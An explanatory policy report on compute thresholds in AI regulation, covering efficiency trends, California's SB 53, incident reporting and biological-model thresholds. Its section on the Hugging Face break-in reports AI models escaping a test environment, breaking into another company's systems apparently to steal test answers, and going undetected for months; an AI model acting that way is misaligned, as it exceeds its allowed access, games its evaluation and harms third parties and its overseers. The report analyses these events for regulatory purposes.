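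A statute could lower its threshold automatically each year as methods improve, but the right rate is uncertain. At 2-fold a year, the threshold would reach 10^25 in early 2027, while at 20-fold it would have reached that level by the summer of 2024. A schedule based on the wrong rate might soon cover university projects, or cover hardly any of the models it was written for.

### Anthropic's disclosure

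Until late 2026, outsiders could only estimate how much compute the best closed models used. On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Californian law uses that figure as its threshold. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), some of the models below the threshold had set new records for ability, which Kaplan credits to rapid algorithmic progress.

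Kaplan gave no totals for individual models and did not explain how Anthropic counts operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) quotes the statement that many of the models used "considerably less" than 10^26, and cites a post that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish made soon afterwards as confirming that the totals include reinforcement learning. If they had covered only pretraining, the true totals might well have been above 10^26.

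It is unclear whether Anthropic counted the operations that generated synthetic training data or the output of larger teacher models. "Most" also allows for exceptions. In a reply to backslashN, the commentator Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, took more than 10^26 operations and that several versions of the mid-sized Opus took less. Nesov had earlier estimated about 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 models. Kaplan writes that outside estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high, and Nesov's earlier estimate seems to have been one of these.

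Random errors in the compute estimates add scatter to the measured link between compute and ability, so the true link could be tighter than it appears. But if outsiders consistently overestimate the compute of the most efficient developers, they underestimate those developers' lead in efficiency, and ability at a given amount of compute varies more than the estimates show.

Anthropic uses a lot of compute, even if its training runs are small. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts its spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million in chip time, so one quarter's spending would pay for roughly 140 such runs. Much of the money goes to serving customers, but some pays for experiments that make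 training more efficient. A rule that counts only the operations used to train the finished model misses those experiments almost entirely. Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

### How well ability predicts risk

A model's general ability is only a rough guide to how well it does a particular task. On individual benchmarks with more than 25 scores, Ho and colleagues' single measure of general ability accounted for an average of 71% of the variance. Claude models did better than predicted on a test of fixing software and worse on a test of working out where a photograph was taken, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. The software test matters much more to a regulator worried about cyberattacks. The mismatch between general and specific ability is greatest for specialised models, such as those trained on biological sequences.

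If compute explains 70% of the variance in general ability, general ability explains 71% of the variance in a particular ability, and the errors are unrelated, then compute explains about half of the variance in that particular ability. Among models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, it explains about 9%. These figures don't account for how people use the models.

Two copies of the same model have the same training compute and underlying ability, but their expected losses can differ greatly. Suppose a model can help people commit fraud, and one user in 10,000 tries to use it that way each year. The figures in this example are invented.

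| How the company offers the model | Attempts a year | Share that succeed | Damage per success | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To 1,000 business customers, strong safeguards | 0.1 | 5% | $20,000 | $100 |
| To 1 million people, strong safeguards | 100 | 5% | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| To 1 million people, weak safeguards | 100 | 50% | $20,000 | $1 million |
| To 1 million people, strong safeguards, with access to email and payments | 100 | 5% | $200,000 | $1 million |
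| As a free download, used with the same tools | 100 | 100% | $200,000 | $20 million |

The free download is the riskiest because users can remove the safeguards from their own copies and the company cannot withdraw it if something goes wrong. The expected loss rises 200,000-fold from the first row to the last, but a compute threshold treats all five copies alike. Similarly, a car insurer that priced by engine size alone would charge the same for a car kept in a museum as for the same model driven as a taxi.

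Many real harms come from AI with hardly any ability. *Bigger Might Not Be Better* (van der Geest, 2025) describes a simple program that the Dutch tax agency used to look for benefits fraud. It singled out people partly by dual nationality and low income, and the wrongful accusations that followed drove families into debt and separated some parents from their children. No compute threshold would cover such a program. But lawmakers did not design the thresholds to catch programs like this, and the EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI in areas such as welfare and policing that apply to models of any size. The case is a good argument against basing all AI law on compute, but a weaker one against using compute to regulate large general-purpose models.

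Ability matters more for catastrophes. A model that has too little knowledge of biology to help anyone make a pathogen poses almost no risk of that kind, however many people use it and however poor its safeguards are. Once a model has enough, its safeguards and users matter a great deal. A correlation across all models therefore understates the importance of ability. The number of users can also be a misleading measure of risk. A company may be the only user of a new model and still lose control of it during a test, as OpenAI did in July 2026 when two of its models broke into Hugging Face.

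Other industries often limit risk directly. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing in American aviation should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers can estimate such figures because they know how often parts fail. The paper considers estimates of AI risk still highly unreliable, and warns that companies required to meet a limit would have a reason to estimate low. It recommends that companies base safeguard decisions mainly on tests of a model's abilities, which are a better proxy for risk than compute and easier to measure than risk itself.

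### The objection of 2024 and the defenders' reply

Much of this was foreseeable. In July 2024 Sara Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, published *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. The company's policy staff summarized the case for lawmakers in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024). They argued that data, training methods and model design, as well as compute, affect a model's ability, and that risk also depends on how people use the model and what its developer has done to make it safe. They expected a growing number of models far below the thresholds to outperform models above them, and warned that developers might aim for the threshold instead of reducing risk.

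Cohere sells AI models and had a commercial interest in the outcome, but that does not make its evidence wrong. Its best examples were small models that outperformed large ones. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, for instance, outperformed Falcon, an older model with 180 billion parameters. Falcon had more than 22 times as many parameters but only about five times as much training compute, because Meta used about 15 trillion training tokens and Falcon's developer about 3.5 trillion. By the usual rule of thumb, training took 7.2 × 10^23 operations for Llama 3 and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon, both well below 10^25. The example showed that rankings by compute can be wrong, but not that any threshold then in law had missed a leading model.

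Defenders of the thresholds had a good answer: a first filter does not have to rank models correctly, as long as it misses very few of the most dangerous ones. Epoch AI listed the weaknesses of compute as a measure but still thought it could identify the models that deserve scrutiny, because the most advanced abilities would probably continue to appear where developers spent the most compute. On this view, a low share of explained variance is not a problem as long as the best models are all above the threshold.

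Anthropic's disclosure is the first strong evidence against the reply for a threshold of 10^26. Some of the models that advanced the field in 2026 were below that level, so the threshold would have missed them. These errors are worse than random ones because a compute threshold tends to miss the most skilled developers, who are also the most likely to make the next dangerous advance. Of two developers with equally capable models, the one with better methods needs less compute and is more likely to fall below the threshold. This resembles an insurance premium that falls as the hidden risk rises.

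The reply is stronger for a threshold of 10^25 operations than for one of 10^26. A developer can get an equally capable model into the lightly regulated class only if its efficiency advantage is larger than the ratio of the leading models' training compute to the threshold. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 operations. If so, matching it below 10^26 requires a threefold advantage, which the industry gains in about seven months at the sixfold annual rate. Matching it below 10^25 requires a thirtyfold advantage, or about 23 months of progress.

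Competitors' models released at about the same time can differ more than threefold in efficiency. GPT-5 used a fifth of Grok 4's compute and scored 0.14 higher, a gain that would have taken 2.3 times as much compute at the Llama rate. OpenAI's total efficiency advantage was therefore about 11-fold, though small errors in the scores could change that figure considerably. GPT-5 would have been above a threshold set at a tenth of Grok 4's compute, but a developer with the same advantage could have matched Grok 4 from just below it. That developer could not have matched Grok 4 from below a threshold set at a thirtieth. Distillation could produce a larger advantage, at least for a company that has a strong model to learn from. For some of Anthropic's smaller models, "considerably less" than 10^26 could conceivably mean less than 10^25, and nobody outside the company can rule that out without totals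 for each model.

Lowering the threshold adds false positives. Epoch AI raises the alternative of placing duties on organisations instead of individual models. A company that spends $10 billion a quarter on compute would then be in the heavily regulated class however efficiently it trained each model, but small developers with unusually good methods would still fall outside it.

Even a filter that catches every leading model addresses only part of the danger, because a dangerous ability stays dangerous after newer models surpass it. At the sixfold rate, a developer could match Fable 5.0 with less compute than the European threshold about two years after Anthropic trained it. backslashN worries that international agreements based on monitoring large groups of chips would fail for this reason, since unmonitored groups would eventually be large enough to train dangerous models. Nesov replies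 that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require, and guesses that matching Fable 5.0 with the methods available in late 2026 would still take about 10^26 operations. The thresholds would then give governments some time to prepare for each new ability before developers outside the heavily regulated class could reproduce it.

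## California's 10^26 threshold and the incidents it did not cover

California set its threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure, and gave no official the power to add models below it. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by using other software) left a test environment at OpenAI and broke into another company's systems. The state said the reporting rules did not cover the event. The law defines which incidents developers must report, and that definition excluded the break-in regardless of the compute threshold.

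### Two proxies and two sets of duties

Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) sorts developers by training compute and then by revenue. Its text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company that trains one, or starts to, is a *frontier developer*. If the company and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a *large frontier developer* and has heavier duties.

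| Duty | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its intended uses | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement | No | Yes |
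| Send the state summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months | No | Yes |

The law uses compute as a proxy for danger and revenue mostly as a proxy for the ability to pay. The legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the leaders. Revenue is also a little informative about risk, since a company with more sales usually reaches more people. But a startup with billions of dollars from investors can train a frontier model before it sells anything, and it would have only the lighter duties. The revenue test also lags behind a company's growth. A frontier developer that earned $100 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would not need a framework until January 2028.

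Revenue is at least hard to manipulate. Few companies would turn away customers to avoid writing a safety framework, and counting affiliates' revenue stops a large company from escaping the requirement by training its models in a small subsidiary.

The legislature narrowed the bill before passing it. In July 2025, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, the bill let the state's attorney general update the definition of a large developer. By September, legislators had removed that power to meet opponents' concerns. According to a second Assembly analysis, their other concessions were to raise the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, drop a requirement for independent audits from 2030, and exclude general-purpose models below the compute threshold.

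Only the legislature can now change the definitions. The state's Department of Technology must review them every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and recommend updates. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can check the result. Training compute does well on all three, so the department may well recommend keeping it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommended that governments be ready to replace the measure itself as well as the threshold.

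New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) finds that all three states rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also puts its heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) says these developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California allows 15 days unless someone is in imminent danger. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time as New York's law. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

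### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well unreleased models could hack, with their usual safeguards switched off. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, apparently to steal the answers to the test. *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing whose models were responsible, and that OpenAI acknowledged its part on July 21.

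*The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* is OpenAI's own account of the break-in. OpenAI considers it the most severe event of its kind that it has found, and attributes it mainly to a highly capable research model that it used only internally. The company first treated the break-in as a security problem, but later concluded that the difficulty of their tasks had led the models to use methods it did not want them to use.

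Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that none of these events triggered California's law.

### Why the law did not require a report

News accounts give different impressions of why the law did not cover the hack. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported the state's position that the hack did not meet the law's "reporting threshold", which readers could easily take to mean 10^26 operations. Constantin stressed that the models were still in testing. The law's text is clearer, requiring a developer to report an event only if the law covers the developer, the model and the type of event.

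OpenAI almost certainly counts as a large frontier developer. Governor Newsom treated it as one in *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which refers to recent incidents from "large frontier developers". The Midas Project, a watchdog group, also treated it as one in its complaint that OpenAI had released its Astra models without the risk assessments it had promised to publish (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

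Whether the law covered the research model is less certain. The law requires developers to report incidents involving their frontier models but only encourages them to report incidents involving other models. OpenAI does not appear to have published the model's training compute, which may have been below 10^26. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan put most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 below that level. A model partway through training also might not count as a frontier model until its total compute passes the threshold. Keeping the model inside the company did not affect whether the law covered it, because the law requires the state's reporting form to include a question about whether an incident involved internal use.

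The type of event is what kept the break-in out. The law recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's parameters, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm. Such a risk involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage.
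- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and a person dies or is injured.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Tests designed to provoke that behavior do not count.

No account of the break-in mentions deaths, injuries or damage anywhere near $1 billion, so only the provision on deception could apply. A lawyer could argue that it did, because the models got around OpenAI's controls and the test was meant to measure hacking, not deception. But a model can escape without deceiving anyone, and someone has to judge whether the escape showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The state's reading is reasonable, but not the only possible one.

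If the state is right, OpenAI would have had no duty to report even if the model had taken 10^27 operations to train, or if the compute threshold had been lowered to 10^25. Newsom's executive order supports this explanation. In it, he asked officials to consider widening the definition of critical safety incidents to cover the recent ones, and none of his four requests concerned the compute threshold. That threshold might also have excluded the break-in, but only OpenAI knows how many operations the model took to train.

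SB 53 did apply to OpenAI's internal testing in some respects. A large frontier developer must explain in its framework how it manages the risk of a model evading oversight inside the company, and must send the state summaries of its internal risk assessments. But a developer can assess only what it notices, and according to the executive order, some of the agents in recent incidents had gone undetected for months.

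### Proposals to widen the law

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law. Constantin reports that OpenAI wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. The proposal would define a serious incident as conduct that could bypass an outside company's security and compromise its confidential information. This definition closely fits the Hugging Face break-in, but it would exclude a model that escaped onto the internet and did nothing further, or one that sabotaged its own developer.

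The request could also help OpenAI commercially. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes OpenAI as saying that its tighter security brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Darren Kimura, a chief executive interviewed for the article, pointed out that competitors may be less able to absorb such costs. The strength of this objection depends on which class of developer would have the new duty, because large frontier developers could probably afford the monitoring, but a startup that had just passed 10^26 operations might struggle.

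Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024. That bill also set a threshold of 10^26 operations for new models and required a training cost of more than $100 million, so it would not have covered smaller models. But it defined incidents more broadly, and the break-in would have been much more likely to qualify. Developers would have had to report events that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, including a model acting on its own when no user had asked it to.

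In November, California's Government Operations Agency delivered *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, the review that Newsom had ordered. The official summary, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped tests and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The agency recommends broader incident reporting and independent testing throughout training, development and release. It also wants the state to be able to order an emergency shutdown and to limit the use of AI that designs its own successors.

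The headline recommendations do not include a new compute figure, but the agency wants the state to set baseline standards for all AI companies. These standards would make the threshold less important, though they would have to be cheap enough for developers of harmless models to meet. None of this is law yet, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

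Eight days before the governor's announcement, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify*, a report by 13 writers (Ziosi, 2026). The report treats the choice of which companies to cover as one that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. It urges the state to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and it describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy.

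If the aim is to gather evidence, more developers should have to report incidents than have to publish frameworks, because a report takes much less work. The definition of an incident should also include near-misses. Suppose 20 developers each average two near-misses a year and one catastrophe in 1,000 years. The state can expect one report every 50 years if they report only catastrophes, but 40 a year if they also report near-misses. SB 53 already removes one reason to hide near-misses by exempting incident reports from the state's public records law.

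### A threshold set too high, or a proxy that ranks badly

The compute threshold may still miss a dangerous model in future, and the right correction depends on why it misses it. In this invented example, the same six models have different expected losses depending on how well compute is assumed to rank them.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Expected loss if compute ranks well | Expected loss if compute ranks badly |
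|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^26 | $40 million | $40 million |
| 1.5 × 10^26 | $25 million | $2 million |
| 8 × 10^25 | $20 million | $1 million |
| 6 × 10^25 | $18 million | $18 million |
| 2 × 10^25 | $2 million | $25 million |
| 1.2 × 10^25 | $1 million | $20 million |

If a model counts as high-risk when its expected loss is at least $10 million, four of the six are high-risk either way. When compute ranks the models well, a threshold of 10^26 is too high because it covers only two of those four, while a threshold of 5 × 10^25 covers all four and no harmless ones.

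When compute ranks the models badly by risk, a threshold of 10^26 covers one high-risk model and one harmless one. A threshold of 5 × 10^25 covers two of each. A threshold of 10^25 covers all four high-risk models, but only because it covers every model in the table. In that case, the state would do better to sort models by something else, such as test results, or to let officials designate individual models, as the European Commission can.

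California probably has both problems to some degree. Better training methods have probably made a threshold fixed in 2023 and copied in 2025 too high, and compute ranks models near a threshold poorly. The compute totals of the models involved in recent incidents would help show which problem is worse. If most were between 5 × 10^25 and 10^26, a lower threshold would cover them with only a modest added burden. But if they were spread down to 10^24, a threshold low enough to cover them all would also cover many harmless models.

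### Requiring both conditions

SB 53's heavier duties apply only to developers that pass both the compute test and the revenue test. In a hypothetical group of 100 developers, 20 are high-risk and 80 are low-risk. Of the high-risk developers, 80% pass the compute test and 75% pass the revenue test. Of the low-risk developers, 25% pass the compute test and 40% pass the revenue test. The example also assumes that developers with the same level of risk are equally likely to pass one test whether or not they pass the other.

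| Who has the heavier duties | High-risk developers covered | False negatives | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those who pass the compute test | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Those who pass the revenue test | 15 | 5 | 32 |
| Those who pass both | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| Those who pass either | 19 | 1 | 44 |

Requiring both tests instead of compute alone removes 12 false positives and adds 4 false negatives. The direction of these changes doesn't depend on the invented percentages, because an extra condition can only take developers out of the class. It therefore can't add false positives or remove false negatives.

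Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the cost of each mistake. The revenue test relieves 16 developers of the heavier duties. If those duties cost each developer $3 million a year, the test saves $48 million a year. Four of the 16 are high-risk, so the test is a net benefit only if the duties would have prevented less than $12 million a year in harm from each of those four, on average. That may well be true for fraud and other ordinary harms, but it is harder to believe for a law about disasters that cost more than $1 billion, if the duties make such disasters less likely.

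Large training runs are expensive, so developers that use a lot of compute tend to have high revenue. The revenue test therefore probably excludes fewer developers than the table suggests. Most of those it excludes will be new companies with wealthy investors, and companies that train large models without selling much.

Adding a cost condition to a compute threshold exempts more computation as prices fall. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* shows that Wiener's earlier bill would have applied to fine-tuned versions of covered models only if the fine-tuning reached an amount of compute set by a state agency and cost more than $10 million. Cost depends mostly on compute, so the two conditions would usually agree at first. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, $10 million bought about 1.4 × 10^25 operations. If the price of computation then halved, it would buy 2.8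 × 10^25, and a developer could do twice as much fine-tuning before the cost condition applied. Better methods would also be making each operation more productive while the exemption grew.

### How much one missed incident proves

The Hugging Face incident is enough to show that SB 53's definition of a reportable incident has a gap. Under the state's reading, a developer does not have to report a break-in that injures nobody, does less than $1 billion in damage and does not involve deceiving the developer, however alarming it is. Legislators can decide that the state should hear about such break-ins without knowing how common they are.

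Showing that 10^26 is the wrong compute threshold would take far more evidence. Even if OpenAI disclosed that the research model took fewer operations than that to train, one miss might be bad luck. Suppose that 90% of serious incidents involve models above the threshold if it is a good one, but only 50% do if it is a bad one, and that an official starts out 80% confident that California's is good. If the official picks one serious incident at random and finds that it involved a model below the threshold, that confidence should fall to 44%.

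But incidents that a law misses attract more attention than those it covers. If 20 serious incidents happen, even the good threshold has an 88% chance of missing at least one. An official who hears only that the law missed an incident, and knows that journalists look for such cases, should remain about 78% confident that the threshold is good.

A threshold can miss many incidents and still help the state decide which models to examine first. Suppose that 5 of 100 models are above the threshold, and that the state learns of 30 incidents, 15 from those five models and 15 from the other 95. The threshold misses half of the incidents, but the average model above it causes 19 times as many as the average model below it, so the state would be right to start with those five.

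California is not collecting the data for this comparison. From January 2027, its Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, but developers have no duty to report incidents with models below 10^26 operations. The state is like an insurer that turns away some applicants and never learns how many accidents they later have. Requiring developers to report serious incidents with models of any size would let the state check whether the threshold is in the right place.

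## Biological models: a lower threshold for a narrower class

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same general threshold as in California's law. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the strings of letters that represent DNA, RNA or proteins, the threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower. The reports covered security against theft and safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and none of the compute thresholds in force in December 2026 is specific to biology.

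### Why biology had its own threshold

Scientists use biological models to predict the shape of a protein or to design an enzyme or a drug. The rule's drafters feared that some of these models could also help someone make a more dangerous pathogen. A threshold of 10^26 operations would have missed all of them, because they are small. Heim and Koessler report that specialised biological tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models.

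Lowering the threshold for every model would have covered many language models. Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, counted 81 models above 10^23 operations by the spring of 2024, 69 of them language models, and another 86 models that might have exceeded that level. The order instead added a second proxy, the type of training data, and lowered the threshold only for biological models, for which compute was a poor guide to risk. Similarly, a fire insurer that normally inspects only large buildings might inspect even small fireworks shops.

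Suppose 100 models fall below the general threshold. The 95 that handle text have an average expected loss of $1 million a year, with a variance of 4. The five that handle biological sequences have an average expected loss of $21 million a year, with a variance of 200. The average for all 100 is $2 million.

between the two groups: 0.95 × (1 − 2)² + 0.05 × (21 − 2)² = 19

within the two groups: 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 200 = 13.8

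Separating the biological models accounts for 58% of the total variance of 32.8, although they make up 5% of the models. The order then divided the biological models again, at 10^23 operations. By the law of total variance, dividing a class cannot increase the average variance within classes, but this second division is useful only if compute separates the dangerous biological models from the harmless ones.

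### Which models passed it

One model had passed the threshold before the order existed. Researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap trained xTrimoPGLM-100B between January and June 2023. It has 100 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens of protein data, so the usual rule puts its training compute at 6 × 10^23 operations, six times the threshold. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* found more than a dozen other models within a factor of ten of the threshold. The United States would have had trouble making the Chinese developers report it.

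Two well-known American models followed. EvolutionaryScale announced ESM3, trained with about 10^24 operations, in June 2024. The Arc Institute released Evo 2 in February 2025, a month after the order was revoked. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion tokens, which took roughly 2.2 × 10^24 operations. The rule therefore probably applied to very few models in the 15 months it was in force.

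In its first count, Epoch AI found that the compute used to train biological models had grown eight- to tenfold a year for six years. It later found that growth had slowed to about 3.7-fold a year for the largest protein language models and 2.2-fold for the largest specialised tools. At the earlier rate, more models might have been expected to cross the threshold. The protein language models also use about ten times as much compute as the specialised tools, so a single threshold for all of biology sorts models partly by type, regardless of risk.

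Outsiders would have struggled to check which models had crossed the threshold. Epoch AI's *Biology AI Models Documentation* had compute estimates for only 147 of 368 models in June 2025, and the least certain of its estimates may be off by a factor of 31. Developers know how much compute they used, so this is a bigger problem for enforcement than for compliance.

The word "primarily" left a larger gap. Meta's Galactica took more than 10^23 operations to train, and its data included protein and genetic databases, but most of it was ordinary text, so the lower threshold probably didn't apply. Epoch AI pointed out that a general model trained with 10^25 operations could train on all of the roughly seven billion known protein sequences and still not be primarily biological. If each sequence takes 200 tokens, they would make up 1.4 trillion of the model's ten trillion tokens. Training on them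 would take about 1.4 × 10^24 operations, or 14 times the lower threshold. A rule that counted only the operations used on biological data would close the gap, but it would also cover any model of that size with more than 1% biological data.

### Rating tools by their potential for misuse

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, instead rated biological tools one at a time in their 2025 Global Risk Index. According to *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), the researchers defined eight categories of tool by function, found 1,131 tools, and narrowed these to 57 of the most advanced. They scored each of the 57 on abilities that someone could misuse and on how mature and available it was, then combined the scores.

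| Rating | Tools | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Red: action recommended | 13 | 23% |
| Amber: consider action | 15 | 26% |
| No immediate action needed | 29 | 51% |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that eight of the 13 tools in the highest group (61.5%) were fully open source.

The ratings are expert judgements about what a tool could do, and there is no record of losses to test them against. The 23% figure is for a shortlist of leading tools, not all 1,131. Because availability raises a tool's score, the high share of open tools in the top group is partly a result of the method.

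Unlike a compute threshold, a rating that counts availability gives developers a reason to take care, because restricting access to a tool can lower its rating.

The score does not include training compute. Most of the 13 were almost certainly below 10^23 operations, because so few biological models were above it. Zakaria notes that developers can build many of these tools with modest compute and open data, and that the usual points of control for large language models may not work for these tools.

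Other evidence suggests that compute is a poor proxy here. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, which covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, concludes that data limits progress more than compute does, and that compute may matter even less for misuse. Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds for general-purpose models, are unsure whether such thresholds make sense in biology. They note that researchers have not established how specialised tools improve with scale, and that a threshold low enough to matter would cover many developers. They think a threshold could make more sense for large language models focused on biology. xTrimoPGLM-100B gives that view some support, since it beat smaller protein models on most tests. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* treats the question as open.

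A compute threshold would also apply mainly to developers who already take some care. *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, by Villalobos and Atanasov, found safeguards in fewer than 3% of biological models, but more often in the most capable ones. The Arc Institute, for example, assessed Evo 2's risks before release and left some viral sequences out of its training data. Most of the other developers are university groups, which have less money for such work.

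### Training data and purpose as proxies

If data limits what these models can do, then the data a model learned from should predict its risk better than the number of operations does. Its purpose should also help predict risk, since a tool that designs new biological material has more obvious potential for misuse than one that sorts laboratory results. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body, makes roughly this distinction by concentrating on design and engineering tools and setting aside defensive and analytic ones. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) sorts tools by capability, accessibility and possible consequences of misuse, and places data analysis in its low-risk tier. It describes its tiers as a heuristic for coordinating policy, not a validated scoring system.

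A developer can get around a rule based on a model's purpose by relabeling the model. Car insurers have long priced by declared use, and a driver who commutes can save money by declaring that the car is only for pleasure. In biology, even an honest label may not show the risk, because the same tool can serve both vaccine research and misuse. A tool's purpose can also change. Google DeepMind built AlphaFold 2 to predict protein structures, and researchers later adapted it to predict the effects of mutations.

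Training data is harder to misdescribe than purpose because it leaves a record, but a regulator has to see that record. A cloud company that only counts a customer's computing operations can't tell whether they were used to train a model on protein data or ordinary text. Developers share the training data for about 46% of the models in Epoch AI's larger database, and a developer with something to hide is unlikely to do so.

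A model's training data can also change after release. Epoch AI warns that when a developer leaves out dangerous sequences but publishes the parameters, someone else can fine-tune the model on those sequences. About one in five of the 1,196 models began as another model. Dangerous abilities may also come from data that isn't itself dangerous. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* points out that organisms share ancestry, so a model may learn something about one group of organisms from the sequences of another. If that effect is strong, restricting a few data sets would achieve little.

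Compute is easier to verify than data or function, but data and function are probably more informative about risk. For biological tools, informativeness seems more important, because an accurately measured proxy is of little use if most of the dangerous tools fall below the threshold. Regulators can use function to decide which tools to examine, then test what those tools can do to correct some of the misclassifications.

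### Proposals that sort by data or function

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, describes an option in which the government would identify the riskiest biological design tools and require risk assessments and safeguards for them, such as giving unrestricted access only to researchers with relevant expertise. The paper also suggests preparing society for wider access to these tools. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, describes its voluntary framework for developers in *Safeguarding against global catastrophe*. The framework combines risk levels for tools with tiers of access and checks on users' legitimacy, so it uses a proxy for the user's intentions as well as one for the tool's abilities. Checking users can't work for the eight top-rated tools that anyone can already download.

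Two American reports of August 2026 also treat biology separately. RAND recommended nine measures against biological attacks that use AI, including protection for certain biological tools and data sets, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). The same tools and data contribute to medical advances, so wrongly restricting them would slow useful research. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) makes separate recommendations for general-purpose models, biological data and biological tools.

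European law only partly covers biological models. The Commission can consider biological sequences when it designates a general-purpose model, but a tool like Evo 2 is probably not a general-purpose model. Its training compute is about 20 times the 10^23 operations in the Commission's indicator, but it produces DNA sequences rather than text, speech or images.

### How far to subdivide

If separating biological models from the rest reduces the variance within classes, separating kinds of biological model should reduce it further. How finely a regulator can divide them depends on the evidence available for each class. In the example of 100 models, suppose a regulator estimates the average risk of biological models by examining five of them. With a variance of 200, the typical error in that estimate is the square root of 200 ÷ 5, or $6.3 million. That is much smaller than the error from using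 the average for all models, which is $19 million too low for the biological ones.

Now suppose the true average for biological models is only $4 million, with the same variance. The average for all 100 models would be $1.15 million, which is $2.85 million too low for the biological ones. A separate estimate from five biological models would still typically be wrong by $6.3 million, so the regulator would do better to keep a single class. It would need data on about 25 biological models before the separate estimate became more accurate.

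Actuaries reduce this problem by blending a small class's own average with that of the larger group, giving the class's own record more weight as data accumulate. If the class's record gets a weight of 20%, a class that averages $21 million inside a group that averages $2 million gets an estimate of $5.8 million. Blending protects against a fluke, but here it also removes most of the difference that justified a separate class.

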